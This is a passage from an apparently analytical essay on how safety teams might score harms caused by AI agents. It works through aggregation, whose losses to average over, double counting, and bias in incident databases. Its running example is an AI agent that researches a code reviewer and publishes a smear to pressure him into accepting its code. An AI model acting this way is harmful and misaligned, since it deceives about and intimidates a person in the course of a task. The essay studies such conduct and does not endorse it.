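| Expected harm, including third parties | 12.7 | 10 | The smear |
| Harm that occurred, with a separate entry for wrongs | 4, and a serious wrong | 10, and a minor wrong | No automatic answer |
| Limits | Ruled out | Not ruled out | The smear |

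Allowing for vulnerable targets isn't enough to reverse the ranking here, but adding third parties is. With different numbers, one of these changes might be enough, or neither might be. A separate entry for wrongs doesn't produce a ranking when the two columns disagree, which is inconvenient for a team with a list of faults to fix. But it makes the team decide openly how much the smear matters, while a single total would hide that decision in the choice of units. If the team uses expected harm instead of actual harm, the smear is worse in both columns, so the columns agree.

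The case for limits is clearest when a wrong would do some good. Suppose the rejected code would save 100,000 users 0.001 units each, or 100 units in total, and the smear would certainly get it accepted. The smear's expected harm is 12.7 units, so someone who compares only totals should want the agent to publish it.

A defender of expected harm can reply that these totals are incomplete, because reviewers who give in to smears will sooner or later accept bad code, and volunteers will leave. This is often true, and may be enough to condemn almost every real smear. But the verdict still depends on the totals. If the software became popular enough, the gains to its users would eventually outweigh these harms too. A limit would still give the maintainer a complaint that could rule out the smear, but expected harm would not.

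An absolute ban on lying needs exceptions, because most people think an agent may lie to a kidnapper about where his victim is hiding. Absolute limits also don't show which of two forbidden acts is worse. A model with hundreds of millions of users will almost certainly deceive or insult somebody eventually, so a ban on creating any system expected to wrong someone would rule out nearly every widely used system. Diberardino and colleagues probably have narrower cases in mind, such as software whose normal operation discriminates.

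Limits therefore work better as restrictions on what people may deliberately do, or knowingly allow, than as scores. An operator shouldn't order a smear, however useful the code is, or leave one online after learning about it. But the operator can only reduce, and perhaps not eliminate, the chance that an agent will smear someone without being told to, and so needs to estimate the expected harm to decide how much more supervision is worthwhile.

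### Whom to average over

The figure of 7.7 depends on who the 1,000 people are. If only 2 of them would lose 500 units, instead of 10, and the other 8 are in the hardy group, the average falls to 3.7. If 30 would lose that much, with the extra 20 coming from the hardy group, it rises to 17.7. The expected harm to the target alone could therefore be well below or well above that of the careless error. A safety team is also likely to know least about the people who affect the average most.

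The population used to score the act should consist of the people the agent might have attacked, given what the operator had set up and could have known. It shouldn't depend on who is choosing. An operator will naturally prefer a group that makes the act look less harmful, such as experienced maintainers who have blogs and know about AI agents, while a critic may prefer everyone whose name is online. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, so the natural population is people who review code for such projects. The operator didn't choose Shambaugh for his composure, so can't use it to narrow the group afterwards.

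Even within the right group, a simple average of the losses may be too low. An agent that researches its target first, as MJ Rathbun did, can find what would hurt that person most, such as an old conviction or a divorce. The score should then use the losses each person would suffer from an attack tailored to them, which could be much larger than those from a standard insult.

Suppose an operator makes sure that his agent smears only people who will laugh it off. The expected harm to the target really is about 1 unit, and he deserves some credit for sparing the others. But he has also singled people out for bad treatment because they can bear it. We can count this as a fault only if we score wrongs separately from expected harm. This is the clearest case in which the two rules give different scores, and it doesn't depend on anyone's bad luck or ignorance.

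Safety teams can deal with some of the uncertainty by publishing a range and naming the population it describes. "Between 4 and 18 units for reviewers of scientific software" is more useful than "7.7", and it lets other people check whether that population was a fair choice.

### Counting dignity and distress twice

Suppose a team gives a smear 5 points for distress and 5 for the attack on the target's dignity. If the team chose the dignity score by asking how humiliated people would feel, it has counted the humiliation twice. The opposite mistake is to give no points for dignity on the assumption that the distress score already covers it. A smear then gets no points on either count if its target feels no distress.

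The long list that Khan and Prithula compiled shows how easily overlaps arise. It has one entry for defamation and public shaming and another for loss of trust and social standing, but losing social standing is much of what makes defamation harmful. They tested whether their broader categories were distinct by removing each in turn and checking whether some harms could no longer be expressed. This test shows that each category is needed, but the categories can still overlap, because each one only has to cover some harm that the others miss.

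AgentDoG 1.5 gives each case a single label, which prevents double counting but discards information. The OECD form lets people tick several boxes, which is harmless as long as nobody adds up the ticks.

A better test is to imagine the target feeling nothing and see what remains. In the smear, the false details and the attempt to frighten a reviewer into changing his mind remain, so they belong in the entry for wrongs. Sleepless nights disappear, so they belong under distress. Lost work and damage to reputation also remain, but they are further harms and need their own figures. Recording the wrong without converting it into points keeps the team from adding the same injury to the total twice.

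Harm theorists who believe people have an interest in being respected may object to the separate entry, because they count the attack on dignity as a harm that belongs in the total. They can include it there if they estimate it without using the target's feelings and leave the separate entry blank. They also have to say how many units of ordinary loss it equals, which is hard to do without first deciding how wrong the act was.

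People can also fill in the separate entry too freely. Diberardino and colleagues discuss a hospital algorithm that was biased against black patients when it assigned extra care. They conclude that it wronged the white patients as well, since the system as a whole treated people unjustly. Many readers will find it odd that patients who received more than their share have a complaint. If everyone who has contact with an unjust system counts as wronged, the entry no longer distinguishes victims from beneficiaries. It would help to require the entry to name a duty and the person or group to whom it is owed. A rough grade of seriousness would also help, by separating a rude email from a fabricated accusation.

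### Whether many small losses outweigh a great one

Scoring by expected harm also raises an old dispute about adding up losses to different people. In another invented case, a safety team can fix only one of two faults. The first has sent 6,000 people a pointless automated message and will do so again, at a loss of 1 unit to each of them. The second will lead to smears that make ten people lose their jobs, at a loss of 500 units each. The totals are 6,000 and 5,000, so a team that simply adds up the losses will fix the first fault and leave the second.

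John Taurek rejected this kind of addition in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. If they were all strangers to him, he would toss a coin. He thought losses to different people don't combine into a larger loss, because nobody suffers the sum. Similarly, nobody loses 6,000 units because of the messages, and each of the ten has far more to lose than anyone who has to delete an email. But few people can accept the coin toss. If numbers never count, a team would have no reason to prefer a fix that saves a hundred careers to one that saves a single career.

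Scanlon keeps the attractive part of Taurek's view by comparing people's complaints one at a time, as in the case of Jones and the football match. But he lets numbers decide between groups whose members face equally serious losses. His view therefore favors the ten people over the 6,000, and a hundred careers over one. It has difficulty with losses that are serious but unequal. If one person would lose 500 units and a thousand others would lose 400 each, it seems perverse to help the one, and Scanlon was inclined to let somewhat smaller losses count when they are serious enough.

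Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) offers a way to decide which losses are serious enough to add up. Each claim is compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and it counts only if the person facing the smaller loss could permissibly spare herself instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. Someone can't let a stranger lose his livelihood to avoid deleting an email, so the 6,000 small claims don't count against the ten large ones. She might be allowed to protect herself from losing 400 units, so the thousand people with that much at stake do count.

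Voorhoeve's test fits most people's judgments about these cases, but it requires a cut-off. Somewhere between 1 unit and 400, one loss counts and a slightly smaller one doesn't count at all. The test can also make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available, because adding a person with a much stronger claim can make other claims irrelevant. Defenders of simple addition think these results are worse than a conclusion about emails that merely sounds bad. They can also point out that the units may be wrong. If deleting a message is one five-hundredth as bad as losing a career, perhaps it is more than a trivial loss.

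For one smear, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because the agent attacks only one of the 1,000 possible targets. The 7.7 is an average over what might happen, so the small losses of the 900 don't outweigh anybody's ruin. But a fault that makes everyone lose exactly 7.7 units would have the same average. Someone who agrees with Scanlon or Voorhoeve will think the smear is worse than that fault, at least once there have been enough attacks that somebody is almost sure to lose 500. A score should therefore report the worst losses and how common they are, as well as the average.

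### When resilient targets tell their own stories

Whatever scoring rule people choose, they need to know how targets fare, and most of the evidence comes from targets who went public. The AI Incident Database lists six reports on the matplotlib case. Shambaugh wrote four of them, and another is the notice of Ars Technica's retraction. If badly hurt targets are less willing to write about what happened, such accounts will make attacks look milder than they are.

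Suppose agents attacked all 1,000 people in the invented example, and 20% of the hardy targets published an account but only 10% of the others did. There would be 180 accounts from hardy targets, nine from people who lost 20 units and one from someone who lost 500. Even if every account were honest, the average loss in them would be about 4.5 units, compared with 7.7 for everyone attacked. With only 100 attacks, there would be about 19 accounts, probably none from the worst-hit group, and the average would be close to 2.

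Published cases could also be more severe than typical ones, because journalists prefer dramatic stories and people with large losses have more reason to sue. An unmoved target gives a reporter little to write about, and Shambaugh's case is unusual partly because it made news at all. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger for attacks by AI agents, so it would be wrong to assume that the published cases are always too mild.

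The databases reflect any bias in the news. The OECD explains in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that its monitor finds events in news coverage and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of what happens. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and organisations.

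Companies' own filings rarely fill the gap. They reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies report a harm mainly when it could cost them money. They did not study calm targets, but a person who doesn't complain, sue or cancel a subscription costs a company nothing, so companies would have the same incentive to leave that person out.

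The OECD is developing a way for anyone to submit incidents directly. This should help people whose cases never interest a journalist, though they would still have to come forward. The form requires information about the submitter, including an email address. That discourages false reports, but it may also put off someone who has just learned what an agent can do with personal details.

Operators have a better starting point, because their logs can list everyone an agent contacted or wrote about. An operator, or preferably an outside researcher, could draw a random sample from that list and ask each person privately how the episode had affected them, then ask again some months later in case a smear had come up when they applied for a job. Some of the worst affected would still not answer, but the researchers would know how many people hadn't responded, which nobody can tell from a collection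 of blog posts.
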